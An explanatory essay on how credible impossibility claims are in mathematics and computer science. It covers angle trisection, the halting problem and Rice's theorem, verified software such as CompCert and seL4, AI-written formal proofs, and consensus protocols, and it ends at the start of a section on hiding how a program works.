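# How credible are impossibility arguments in engineering and computer science

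## What an impossibility claim asserts

An impossibility claim is a statement that no one can do a given task with given means to a given standard. Mathematicians have made such claims since antiquity. Engineers and computer scientists make them about machines, programs, ciphers and, more recently, AI systems. An infeasibility claim is a statement that a task, though possible in principle, requires more time, computation or money than anyone has. People use both kinds of claim to decide which projects to abandon, so it matters how reliable the claims are.

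An impossibility claim has the same logical form as a claim about all cases. The historian of mathematics Lützen (2019), in *The history of mathematical impossibility*, points out that any impossibility theorem can be rewritten as a positive statement of this kind. Fermat's last theorem is usually stated as the impossibility of finding positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. It could equally state that the two sides differ for all such numbers. In his account, mathematicians prefer the negative wording where experience leads people to expect a solution. For example, 3² + 4² = 5², so one might expect cubes that work the same way. An impossibility claim is therefore always about everything in some collection, such as every number, every method or every program, and what it rules out depends on what the collection includes.

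### The parts of a claim

To judge an impossibility claim, a reader has to identify the task, the permitted means, and the standard of success. The permitted means may be a set of tools, a budget, or every program that anyone could ever write. The standard may require a method to work in every case or only in most, and with certainty or only with high probability. Some claims also have a time limit, for example that nobody will read a certain encrypted message within fifty years.

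In conversation people tend to drop one or more of these parts, and the omission often changes the conclusion. Quite plausibly, no filter can stop every spam email while letting every legitimate one through, since one reader may welcome a message that another considers junk. A filter that errs on one message in a thousand is still useful, but somebody who heard only that "spam filtering is impossible" would wrongly conclude that no filter is worth having.

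### A worked example: trisecting an angle

The classical case is angle trisection, the division of an angle into three equal parts. The task, as Greek geometers set it, is to trisect any given angle. The permitted means are a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The standard is an exact result after a finite number of steps, with no time limit. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no method meets all these conditions.

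Wantzel turned the geometry into algebra. Finding the point where a line or circle crosses another means solving an equation with no power higher than x². *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?* (Lützen, 2009) reconstructs his argument. Wantzel first showed that any compass-and-straightedge construction corresponds to a chain of such quadratic equations, each of which may use the solutions of the earlier ones. He then combined the chain into a single equation, whose degree (its highest power) doubles with every link and is therefore a power of 2. The hard step was to show that if the chain is as short as possible, this final equation is irreducible, meaning that it does not factor into simpler equations with rational coefficients. Finally, he showed that trisection leads to an irreducible equation of degree 3, which is not a power of 2.

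For example, trisecting a 60° angle requires constructing a 20° angle, which is equivalent to constructing a segment of length cos 20°. Because cos 60° is 1/2, the triple-angle formula, cos 3θ = 4 cos³θ − 3 cos θ, gives 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0 for x = cos 20°. Substituting y = 2x simplifies this to y³ − 3y − 1 = 0. If that cubic factored, it would have a rational root. The only candidates are 1 and −1, but the left side equals −3 at 1 and 1 at −1, so the cubic does not factor. A 20° angle therefore cannot be constructed with compass and straightedge, so no method using only those tools can trisect every angle.

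Yet Archimedes knew how to trisect an angle with a ruler that carries two marks. Let B be the corner of the angle, and draw a circle around B whose radius equals the distance between the marks. One arm of the angle crosses the circle at a point A. Extend the other arm backwards through B, well past the circle. Then lay the ruler through A, and slide and turn it until one mark sits on the circle, at C, and the other on the extended line outside the circle, at D. Now AB, BC and CD are all equal, so the triangles BCD and ABC each have two equal angles. If the angle at D is b, the angles of triangle ABC at A and C are each 2b, and the original angle is 2b + b = 3b, exactly three times the angle at D.

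Instead of changing the tools by using a marked ruler, one can keep the compass and straightedge and accept an approximation. These tools can halve any angle, and repeated halving gives a quarter of it, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and so on. The sum 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … converges to one third. For an angle of 60°, three terms already give 19.69°, and more terms give any desired accuracy. One can also restrict the task to particular angles such as 90°, a third of which, 30°, is easy to construct. Wantzel's theorem is compatible with all three approaches.

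### Upheld, refuted, bypassed

The impossibility of trisection is a bypassed claim. It is true as stated, but people reached the practical goal by changing the task, the means or the standard. A refuted claim turned out to be false as stated. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power could not be written as the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers, and a counterexample disproved this in 1966: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. An upheld claim still stands, and so does the practical limit that people took it to set. Fermat's last theorem is an upheld claim, because Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994 and there is no point in searching for a counterexample.

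These labels describe the claim, which can be true even if its published proof is flawed. Trisection provides two examples. In the 17th century, René Descartes argued that the construction is impossible because compass-and-straightedge problems lead to quadratic equations, whereas trisection leads to a cubic. Lützen thinks the idea is good but the argument is far from satisfactory, because Descartes translated the geometry into algebra imprecisely and was vague about why the cubic should not reduce to several quadratics. Many of Descartes's contemporaries apparently accepted the argument, and in the early 19th century many mathematicians thought the question had been settled in the 17th. Wantzel's proof also contained a minor mistake, which nobody seems to have noticed until Robin Hartshorne pointed it out in 2000. The Danish mathematician Julius Petersen seems to have given the first completely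 rigorous proof in the 1870s.

The error in Wantzel's proof survived for 163 years, even though the problem was famous, because hardly anyone read the proof. Lützen found only one reference to it in the 19th-century literature on the classical problems, in Petersen's doctoral thesis, which was in Danish. The proof was also hard to follow. Lützen's reconstruction is about three times as long as the original, partly because Wantzel relied on two lemmas (auxiliary results) without stating them. The age of a proof is thus a poor guide to how well people have checked it. If a proof has a serious flaw, its claim becomes a conjecture again until somebody supplies a sound proof. The flaw is not evidence that the task is possible, and in this case the theorem was true all along.

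### The cost of computing

Many claims in computer science concern how much computation a task requires. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can follow, such as the school method for long multiplication. Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by its worst case, which is how it performs on the hardest possible input, rather than by how it performs on the inputs that occur in practice. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list of a thousand may find it at once, but in the worst case has to read all thousand entries.

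An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The usual contrast is with exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, which a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Problems are intractable if they are solvable in principle but the number of steps they require grows too fast in this way.

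Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where the solution can be painstaking to find but takes seconds to check. The class NP contains the problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time, and the class P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same. It dates from 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*) and was still open in late November 2026.

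A reduction translates one problem into another so that any method for solving the second also solves the first. Sudoku reduces to a colouring problem in which each cell becomes a point, and two points are joined if their cells share a row, column or box. The task is to colour the points with nine colours so that no two joined points match, with the printed digits as colours already in place. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP to which every other problem in NP reduces in polynomial time. Sudoku on boards of unlimited size is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. This hardness concerns the worst case as boards grow, and a laptop can still solve a newspaper Sudoku in a fraction of a second.

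### Five kinds of backing

The strongest support for an impossibility claim is a theorem about all programs, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. The theorem covers every program that anyone could write, so faster hardware and cleverer programmers make no difference as long as the task and the standard for success stay the same.

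In a proof, a model is a simplified description of a system and its resources. Even if the mathematics is beyond doubt, a theorem about a model applies to a real system only to the extent that the system fits that description. Wantzel's theorem, for example, assumes an infinitely long straightedge with no marks, whereas most rulers are short and marked.

A conjectured bound is a limit on resources that researchers believe but have not proved. The best known is P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists think is true. Such conjectures sometimes become theorems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the result in terms of the permanent, a certain sum of products over an n-by-n table of numbers. No circuit of additions and multiplications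 computes the permanent with a number of gates polynomial in n, although such circuits exist for the closely related determinant.

A cipher's security rests on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that a particular mathematical problem is infeasible to solve. Basu and Sabin note that a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to confirm such an assumption, because researchers could still find shortcuts for the specific problems behind modern encryption. A proof of P = NP would not necessarily make those problems feasible to solve either, since it might not provide a usable algorithm. An algorithm with a running time of n¹⁰⁰, for example, is polynomial but too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

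Impossibility claims that rest on expert judgment have the weakest backing, since they offer reasons but no proof. In the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. The philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only a practical impossibility, and only for current mathematical techniques. If Rapaport is right, their argument about current techniques doesn't support their conclusion about all techniques.

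| Kind of claim | Task | Permitted means | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about all programs | Tell whether a program will ever stop | Any program | Correct for every program and input |
| Theorem about a model | Trisect an angle | Compass and unmarked straightedge | Exact, for every angle, in finitely many steps |
| Conjectured bound | Solve an NP-complete problem | Any algorithm | Correct on every input, in polynomial time |
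| Hardness assumption | Break a cipher without the key | Computing power an attacker can afford | More than a lucky guess, while the secret still matters |
| Expert judgment | Build artificial general intelligence | Any, though the argument covers current mathematics | The broad abilities of a human mind |

The ranking reflects only how well each claim is supported, not how much it limits people in practice. A cipher that rests on an unproved assumption may well stop an attacker for decades. Wantzel proved that some angles cannot be trisected with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but anyone with a marked ruler can trisect them.

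### Claims about AI

A learned system is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data and feedback, not from rules written by hand. The developers of a chatbot, for example, choose a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its answers score well. Nobody writes down or fully knows the rules that those numbers amount to. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The statement that alignment is impossible leaves nearly every part of the claim open, and one reading could be true while another is false. It could mean that no program can certify every possible AI system as safe on every input, which might be provable as a theorem. It could also mean that companies in a hurry will not achieve alignment in time with the methods they have, which is a judgment about what will happen by a deadline.

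In 2021 Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed impossibility theorems that bear on AI and sorted them by mechanism, meaning the reason the task fails. Deduction covers limits that follow from logic, like Turing's. Indistinguishability covers cases in which two situations look the same to an observer but require different responses. Induction covers limits on what anyone can infer from a finite number of observations. Tradeoffs covers sets of desirable properties that no system can have all at once. The standard example is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no election procedure can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Intractability covers limits that come from the computing resources a task requires.

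Grouping impossibility claims by how they are proved gives partly different results from grouping them by what supports them. Proofs by deduction correspond fairly well to theorems about all programs. Proofs from indistinguishability, induction and tradeoffs are mostly theorems about a model, so their relevance depends on how well the model fits the real system. Intractability results often depend on a conjectured bound, because NP-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP. The grouping by proof method comes from a survey of theorems, so it has no separate category for hardness assumptions or expert judgments.

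Brcic and Yampolskiy found that certain theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their application. Such an assumption is usually a restriction on the task or the means that the headline version of the theorem omits. For example, "nobody can trisect an angle" omits the restriction to straightedge and compass. Brcic and Yampolskiy also concluded that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. That conclusion does not cover a 99.9% guarantee, and whether 99.9% would be good enough depends on how much harm a single failure would do.

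## Questions that no program can always answer

The best-known impossibility theorem in computer science concerns the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Running the program can only confirm that it stops. If it is still going after a year, it might run forever or finish a minute later. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one will run forever, but nobody could be sure of that until Wiles proved the theorem. A similar search for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture about fifth powers does stop. A program that solved the halting problem would have settled both questions.

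### The halting proof

The usual proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present it in essentially these steps:

1. Suppose that a program H takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as the input to another program or to itself. A word counter, for example, can count the words in its own code.
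3. Use H to build a new program Q. Given a program p, Q first runs H to find out whether p would halt with its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", Q enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", Q stops at once.
4. Run Q on its own text. If Q halts, then H must have output "halts", in which case Q entered the endless loop and did not halt. If Q does not halt, then H must have output "runs forever", in which case Q stopped at once.
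5. Both cases are contradictory. Building Q from H is routine, so H cannot exist.

The argument does not depend on any particular programming language or machine. Textbooks usually credit it to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu think this needs qualifying. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and the word "halt" does not appear in his paper. He did prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever print a given symbol, a question that translates easily into the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

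The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has only finitely many states, so a program that runs long enough without new input must return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. A checker could in principle detect an endless loop by waiting for a repeated state. But 300 bits of memory already have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop has billions of bits. This brute-force method is therefore infeasible on a real machine, even though the problem is decidable there.

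### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result about properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it produces for each input. Two programs that produce the same outputs and run forever on the same inputs share all such properties, even if their code differs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of this kind is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

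The theorem applies to properties such as "outputs the correct income tax for every salary", but not to "has fewer than a thousand lines", because that concerns the program's text and a checker can count the lines. It covers most of what users want to know about a program's results, and some writers apply it to whether an AI system is aligned.

The proof reduces the halting problem to the tax problem. Suppose that a program R could decide whether any given program computes the tax correctly for every salary, and let G be a program that does. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we can write a program T that takes a salary, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then runs G on the salary. If p halts on x, T computes the correct tax for every salary. If p runs forever on x, T outputs nothing. R would therefore accept T exactly when p halts on x, which would solve the halting problem.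 The same construction works for any non-trivial property that is absent from programs that run forever on every input. If those programs do have the property, the argument applies to its opposite.

### Cohen's virus

Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California in the early 1980s, applied the same kind of self-reference to virus detection. He defined a computer virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose that a detector D classifies every program correctly. Someone could then write a program C that runs D on its own code. If D classifies C as a virus, C does nothing. If D classifies C as harmless, C infects other programs. D is wrong about C in both cases, so no program can detect every virus without error.

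Cohen's program C is tailored to one detector, and a different detector might catch it. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White extended the result to all detectors by describing a virus that alters its own code as it spreads, so that no detector can catch every variant without also flagging some clean programs. Both results rule out only error-free detection, and antivirus software is useful without it. An operating system can also prevent this kind of infection without detecting the virus, by denying programs permission to change one another's files.

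### What a checker can still do

These theorems rule out a checker that always gives an answer, never approves a bad program and never rejects a good one. A checker that lacks one of these features can exist, and its practical value depends on how often it helps. Computer scientists call a checker sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property being checked, and complete if it approves every program that has it. For safety-critical work, engineers usually choose a sound but incomplete checker, which sometimes outputs "don't know" or rejects a good program.

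The theorems also allow proofs that a particular program halts. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers a and b. It repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder from dividing a by b, until the second number is 0. Starting from (48, 18), the pairs are (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and the answer is 6. Each remainder is a whole number that is at least 0 and less than the divisor, so the second number falls by at least 1 at every step until it reaches 0. The algorithm therefore stops after at most b steps, for any starting a and b.

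Such a quantity is called a ranking function, and it can be hard to find. For example, one loop halves a number n if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Starting from 27, n climbs as high as 9,232 before reaching 1 after 111 steps, so n itself cannot be the ranking function.

Terminator, a tool that Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented in 2006, automatically searches for ranking functions, which can prove that a program eventually stops. They tried it on Windows device drivers, the programs through which the operating system controls hardware such as printers, where an endless loop can freeze the whole computer. It could handle code more than 20,000 lines long. If Terminator finds no proof, it may report a path on which the program could loop forever, though some of these reports are false alarms, or it may fail to finish.

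Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed in Paris, checks programs written in the language C for errors such as division by zero and reading past the end of a list. It is sound, meaning that it reports every possible error of these kinds, along with some that cannot occur. On 132,000 lines of flight-control software, the starting version raised 1,200 false alarms, which the developers reduced to 11 by refining the analysis. In November 2003 Astrée proved, with no false alarms, that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. The developers had tailored it to this family of programs, which avoid features that are hard to analyse, such as functions that call themselves.

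Some checkers go further and accept only programs written to be checkable. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, includes a small programming language in which a function may call itself only if Coq can confirm that the calls will end, for instance because each call works on a smaller piece of the data. Coq therefore rejects some functions whose calls would end, but Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the language suffices "with some ingenuity" to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor.

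### The 1979 case against proving programs correct

Proving particular programs correct might be hopeless in practice even if nothing in logic prevents it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification, the attempt to prove that a program meets its specification, is "bound to fail". They extended this claim to any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task. Their conclusion was an expert judgment that rested on several premises.

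They began by arguing that a formal chain of logic plays almost no part in how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Instead, a mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, referees examine it, and readers restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. An 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw. The long-unnoticed mistake in Wantzel's little-read proof fits this account well.

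They also argued that program verifications are long and shallow, so nobody will read them, discuss them or build on them. Without that social process, people can only accept a verification on faith. They did not expect machines to take over the work either. They thought formal proofs were far too long. Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from formal logic had filled three volumes without getting beyond the elementary facts of arithmetic. Even supporters of verification doubted that anyone could build a reliable automatic verifier.

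They also denied that success with small programs would carry over to large ones. Euclid's algorithm has a short specification that has been stable for centuries, whereas a billing system's is long, peculiar to one company and liable to change every day. Changing one line can wreck a program, and they saw no reason why a proof about the old version should help with the new one. They pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system.

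Their last premise concerned the specification. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and the step from that idea to a formal specification cannot itself be formal. Real specifications are also complicated; the payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. A programmer whose program passes the verifier would know that it matches its specification, but not whether it is safe or what it does outside its intended limits.

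According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the paper led to cuts in funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field.

### A verified compiler and a verified kernel

CompCert, the compiler that Leroy describes, translates a large subset of C into instructions for the PowerPC, a processor common in aircraft electronics. Its central theorem covers every source program that cannot go wrong, for example by reading outside an array. If CompCert compiles such a program without reporting an error, the resulting code behaves as the source prescribes. The theorem does not guarantee that compilation will succeed, and Leroy remarks that a compiler that always reported an error would satisfy it too, although it would be useless.

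One step in the CompCert compiler shows how a sound but incomplete check can save work. A processor has a small number of fast storage slots, called registers, and two values in use at the same time must not share one. Assigning values to registers is a colouring problem, like Sudoku. The method for finding a good colouring was difficult to prove correct, so CompCert uses unproved code to find one and then tests the result with a simple checker that Leroy's team proved correct. If the test fails, compilation stops with an error.

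The work took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%. The compiled code ran only 12% slower on average than code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimisation level. By 2018 the project had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

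The other main example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. Its developers proved that the C code does what an abstract specification prescribes, which implies that the kernel never crashes. The research group Trustworthy Systems puts the verified code at 7,500 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or roughly 27 lines of proof per line of code. Design, documentation, programming, proof and the development of new tools took about 25 person-years.

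Both proofs depend on unverified assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues assumed in *seL4* that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the kernel's 600 lines of assembly were correct. Their later paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, removed the dependence on the compiler by proving that the kernel's binary matches the C code. CompCert's users had to trust, among other things, its unverified parser, Coq itself, and the formal descriptions of C and of the PowerPC instructions.

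CompCert and seL4 refute the 1979 claim by De Millo and colleagues that nobody could verify a system large enough for real work. They were probably right that hardly anyone would read such proofs, but they had considered only proofs that people read and verifiers that work without people. For CompCert and seL4, people wrote the proofs and a machine checked them. Coq rechecks each finished proof with a small program, so a user has to trust that program rather than tens of thousands of lines of argument.

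Tests also give this trust some support. In 2011 the developers of Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler errors, reported finding errors in every compiler they tried. After about six years of processor time, CompCert was the only one for which Csmith could not find a program that it translated wrongly. A reader quoted this result in a comment on *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton 2019), in which Lipton looks back at the 1979 paper he co-wrote.

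The premise that small proofs do not add up to large ones has also held up poorly. CompCert consists of 14 passes, each with its own proof, and Leroy shows that if two passes preserve a program's behaviour, so does their combination. The developers of seL4 have also maintained and extended its proof as the kernel has changed, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026).

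The labor required remained a serious limit. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code. At seL4's rate of about 300 verified lines per person-year, a comparable proof for Linux would take about 100,000 person-years. This is a crude extrapolation, but it helps to explain why most software has no such proof. In 2019, Lipton still agreed with the computer scientist Harry Lewis that formal verification of large software systems was rare.

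### Cheap proofs in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. Dozens of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) wrote it in 11 days in the proof assistant Lean, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Mathematicians had expected formalisation, which is translating the proof into a form that a computer can check, to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines and relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems.

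Martin (2026) describes a faster second run in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, in which 1,000 agents produced the proof again in 28.7 hours, at one-seventh of the original length and without a researcher directing them. The agents had a head start because they received 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 auxiliary results that the first run had proved. The difference in length also shows that line count is a poor measure of work. The first Fermat proof is 65 times as long as seL4's, but part of that length is padding.

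On 26 October, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Nine days after releasing the proof, the company published a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines (Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*).

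De Millo and colleagues wrote that almost all theorems would never have a formal proof, and that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. Both claims now look doubtful. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 34 noteworthy points where it had to depart from the published arguments. In the most substantial case, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to use a different route for the Unbalanced Group Theorem (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

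Proofs about software have not necessarily become equally easy to produce. The agents in both projects started from published proofs, whereas most programs come without even an informal argument for their correctness. Some direct evidence suggests that AI systems still struggled with software proofs in early 2026. Zhang et al. reported a success rate of about 54% in one test of their AI prover. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two AI models correctly identified a sample theorem as coming from seL4 but misapplied a standard proof command. Both results predate the Fermat proof by more than six months, so current systems may well do better.

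If they do, the objection about changing software will be much weaker, because a company could have its proofs redone after every change. The objection about specifications would remain. Fermat's last theorem can be stated in one line, and Anthropic could confirm automatically that its agents had proved the same statement that Lean's main mathematical library contains. CompCert needed about 4,200 lines just to define the languages involved, and Leroy considers the most delicate remaining uncertainty to be whether those definitions match the C standard and common practice. Even so, a compiler is a favourable case, because the C standard existed before anyone wrote CompCert. For a payroll system, somebody would first have to turn thousands of rules and exceptions into exact statements, and even a perfect proof would not reveal a mistake in those statements. A spam filter may have no exact statement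 to prove, because its users disagree about what counts as junk.

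## Proofs that hold only for a model of the system

An impossibility proof depends on its model much as a correctness proof depends on its specification. If the model leaves out something that real systems have, such as a clock, or sets a standard that no user needs, engineers may be able to bypass the theorem. This has happened, at least in part, with theorems about agreement between computers, hiding how a program works, and privacy in databases.

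### Agreement when a computer may crash

Banks keep copies of their records on several computers so that one crash does not stop the service. The copies must match, so either every copy should record a withdrawal or none should. Getting the computers to agree is called the consensus problem, and it is easy as long as nothing fails.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol solves the consensus problem in an asynchronous network if even one computer may crash. A deterministic protocol is a set of rules, with no random choices, for what each computer sends and when it decides. A network is asynchronous if there is no limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a computer may run.

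In their model, each computer starts with a 0 or a 1 (say, 1 for "record the withdrawal") and can irrevocably choose 0 or 1 once. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but possibly very late and out of order. The computers have no synchronised clocks, so a protocol cannot include a rule such as "give up after ten seconds". At most one computer may crash, meaning it stops for good without warning. The others cannot tell whether a silent computer has crashed or is only slow.

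A protocol succeeds if no two computers decide differently, both decisions are possible (which excludes a protocol that always picks 0), and at least one computer eventually decides. This standard is low, since a useful protocol would have to get every working computer to decide. The low standard and the reliable network make the theorem stronger, because a task that is impossible under easy conditions is also impossible under harder ones.

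The proof uses snapshots of the system, each recording every computer's state and all messages in transit. A snapshot is undecided if the result can still be either 0 or 1. Suppose some protocol meets the standard.

1. At least one starting snapshot is undecided. Otherwise the starting values alone would fix the decision, with some combinations leading to 0 and others to 1. By changing one computer's value at a time, we can get from a combination of one kind to a combination of the other. Somewhere along the way, two combinations that differ only in the value of a single computer p must lead to different decisions. But p may crash before it sends anything. The other computers then receive the same information in both cases and must make the same decision, which is a contradiction.
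2. The system can always stay undecided a little longer. Take an undecided snapshot and any message on its way to a computer p. The claim is that the network can deliver this message, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the system undecided. If not, there would be a moment at which delivering the message immediately leads to 0, while delivering it just after one other step leads to 1. If another computer took that other step, the order would make no difference, since neither step affects the other. So p must take both steps. Now suppose that p falls silent at this moment. The others must decide without it, because it may have crashed. If p was only slow, however, it can resume and take its steps in the order that leads to the opposite decision. This is again a contradiction.
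3. Repeat step 2 forever, taking the computers in turn and always delivering the oldest waiting message. Every message arrives and every computer keeps running, but no computer ever decides.

No computer crashes in this endless run. The run is possible because a computer could crash, so the others must be ready to decide without it. The run also requires unlucky message delays at every step, so the theorem describes a worst case and does not imply that a typical run will fail.

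A small change to the model reverses the result. In the same paper, Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that works if all crashes happen before it starts and a majority of the computers are running. With 101 computers, it can tolerate 50 that crashed before the start, whereas no protocol can tolerate one that may crash midway. They concluded that their theorem did not make consensus unsolvable in practice, but showed a need for more realistic assumptions about timing and for less stringent requirements.

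### Ways around the theorem

One way to avoid this impossibility is to let the computers make random choices. Soon after Fischer and colleagues first announced their result, Ben-Or (1983) published a protocol that does this in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*. It runs in rounds and requires that fewer than half of the computers crash. Suppose there are five computers and two may crash. In each round, every computer sends its current value to all five, including itself, and waits for three values to arrive. If all three are the same, it sends out an endorsement of that value. Otherwise, it sends a blank. It then waits for three of these second messages. If all three are endorsements, it decides on the endorsed value. If only one or two are, it adopts that value for the next round. If all three are blank, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

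Two values cannot both receive endorsements in the same round, because each would need three of the five computers to hold it. If one computer decides on a value, at least three computers have endorsed it. Any other computer that waits for three messages therefore receives at least one endorsement, so it adopts the same value and decides on it in the next round.

If all five computers flip coins, the coins all match with probability 1/16, and agreement follows. An endless run remains logically possible, but its probability is zero. The method can be slow with many computers. With 21, the chance that all the coins match is about one in a million, and Ben-Or acknowledges that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of computers. The expected number of rounds stays constant if the number of possible crashes is at most roughly the square root of the number of computers.

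Another solution is to assume a little more about time. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) gives protocols for networks with a limit on message delays. In one version of its model, the protocol's designer does not know the limit. In another, the designer knows the limit, but it holds only after some unknown moment, and messages may be late or lost before then. The protocols for this version reach a decision within a bounded time after that moment.

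Before the network settles down, the protocols may fail to decide, but they never produce conflicting decisions. A protocol that allowed conflicts in a badly behaved network would also break the rules in one that eventually behaves well, because the network could settle down after the conflict. The weaker timing assumption reduces the number of crashes a protocol can survive. If the limits on timing are known and always hold, a protocol can tolerate any number of crashes. If they hold only eventually, surviving t crashes takes at least 2t + 1 computers, or 3t + 1 if faulty computers may also send false messages.

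Paxos, a widely used protocol, keeps the asynchronous model and gives up guaranteed termination. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) describes how it works. A computer that wants to propose a value picks a number and asks a majority of the computers to promise to ignore any proposal with a lower number. Each computer that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any. The proposer must use the value from the highest-numbered proposal reported, and may choose any value if none was reported. A value is final once a majority has accepted the same proposal.

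For example, suppose computers 1, 2 and 3 out of five have accepted "record the withdrawal" as proposal 7. Another computer then makes proposal 8 and collects promises from computers 3, 4 and 5. Computer 3 reports the withdrawal, so proposal 8 must also be to record it. Any two majorities of the five computers share at least one member, so no later proposal can reverse the decision.

Two proposers can still block each other forever. One collects promises for proposal 1, but before it can finish, the other collects promises for proposal 2, so the computers ignore proposal 1. The first proposer tries again with proposal 3, which blocks proposal 2, and so on. Systems that use Paxos avoid this by electing a leader, which makes all the proposals. Lamport notes that, because of the 1985 theorem, a reliable election must use either randomness or real time, for example by replacing a leader that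 has been silent for too long. *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998), his original account, presents the protocol as the rules of a fictional legislature whose members carry hourglasses for this purpose. If a timeout is wrong and two computers act as leader, they delay the decision but never cause conflicting ones.

These protocols therefore bypass the 1985 theorem. The paper by Dwork and colleagues won the Dijkstra Prize in 2007, and the citation published by the distributed computing conference DISC (2007) credits it with giving practitioners the right tool for building systems that survive faults. But none of these protocols can guarantee an answer by a fixed time while message delays are unlimited. If a network failure prevents any majority of the bank's computers from communicating with one another, the bank must either refuse withdrawals or risk inconsistent records. Consensus also takes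 considerable resources even when it works. Lampson reports in *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus* that practical systems reserve it for emergencies and otherwise use leases, which are locks that expire after a set time.

### Hiding how a program works

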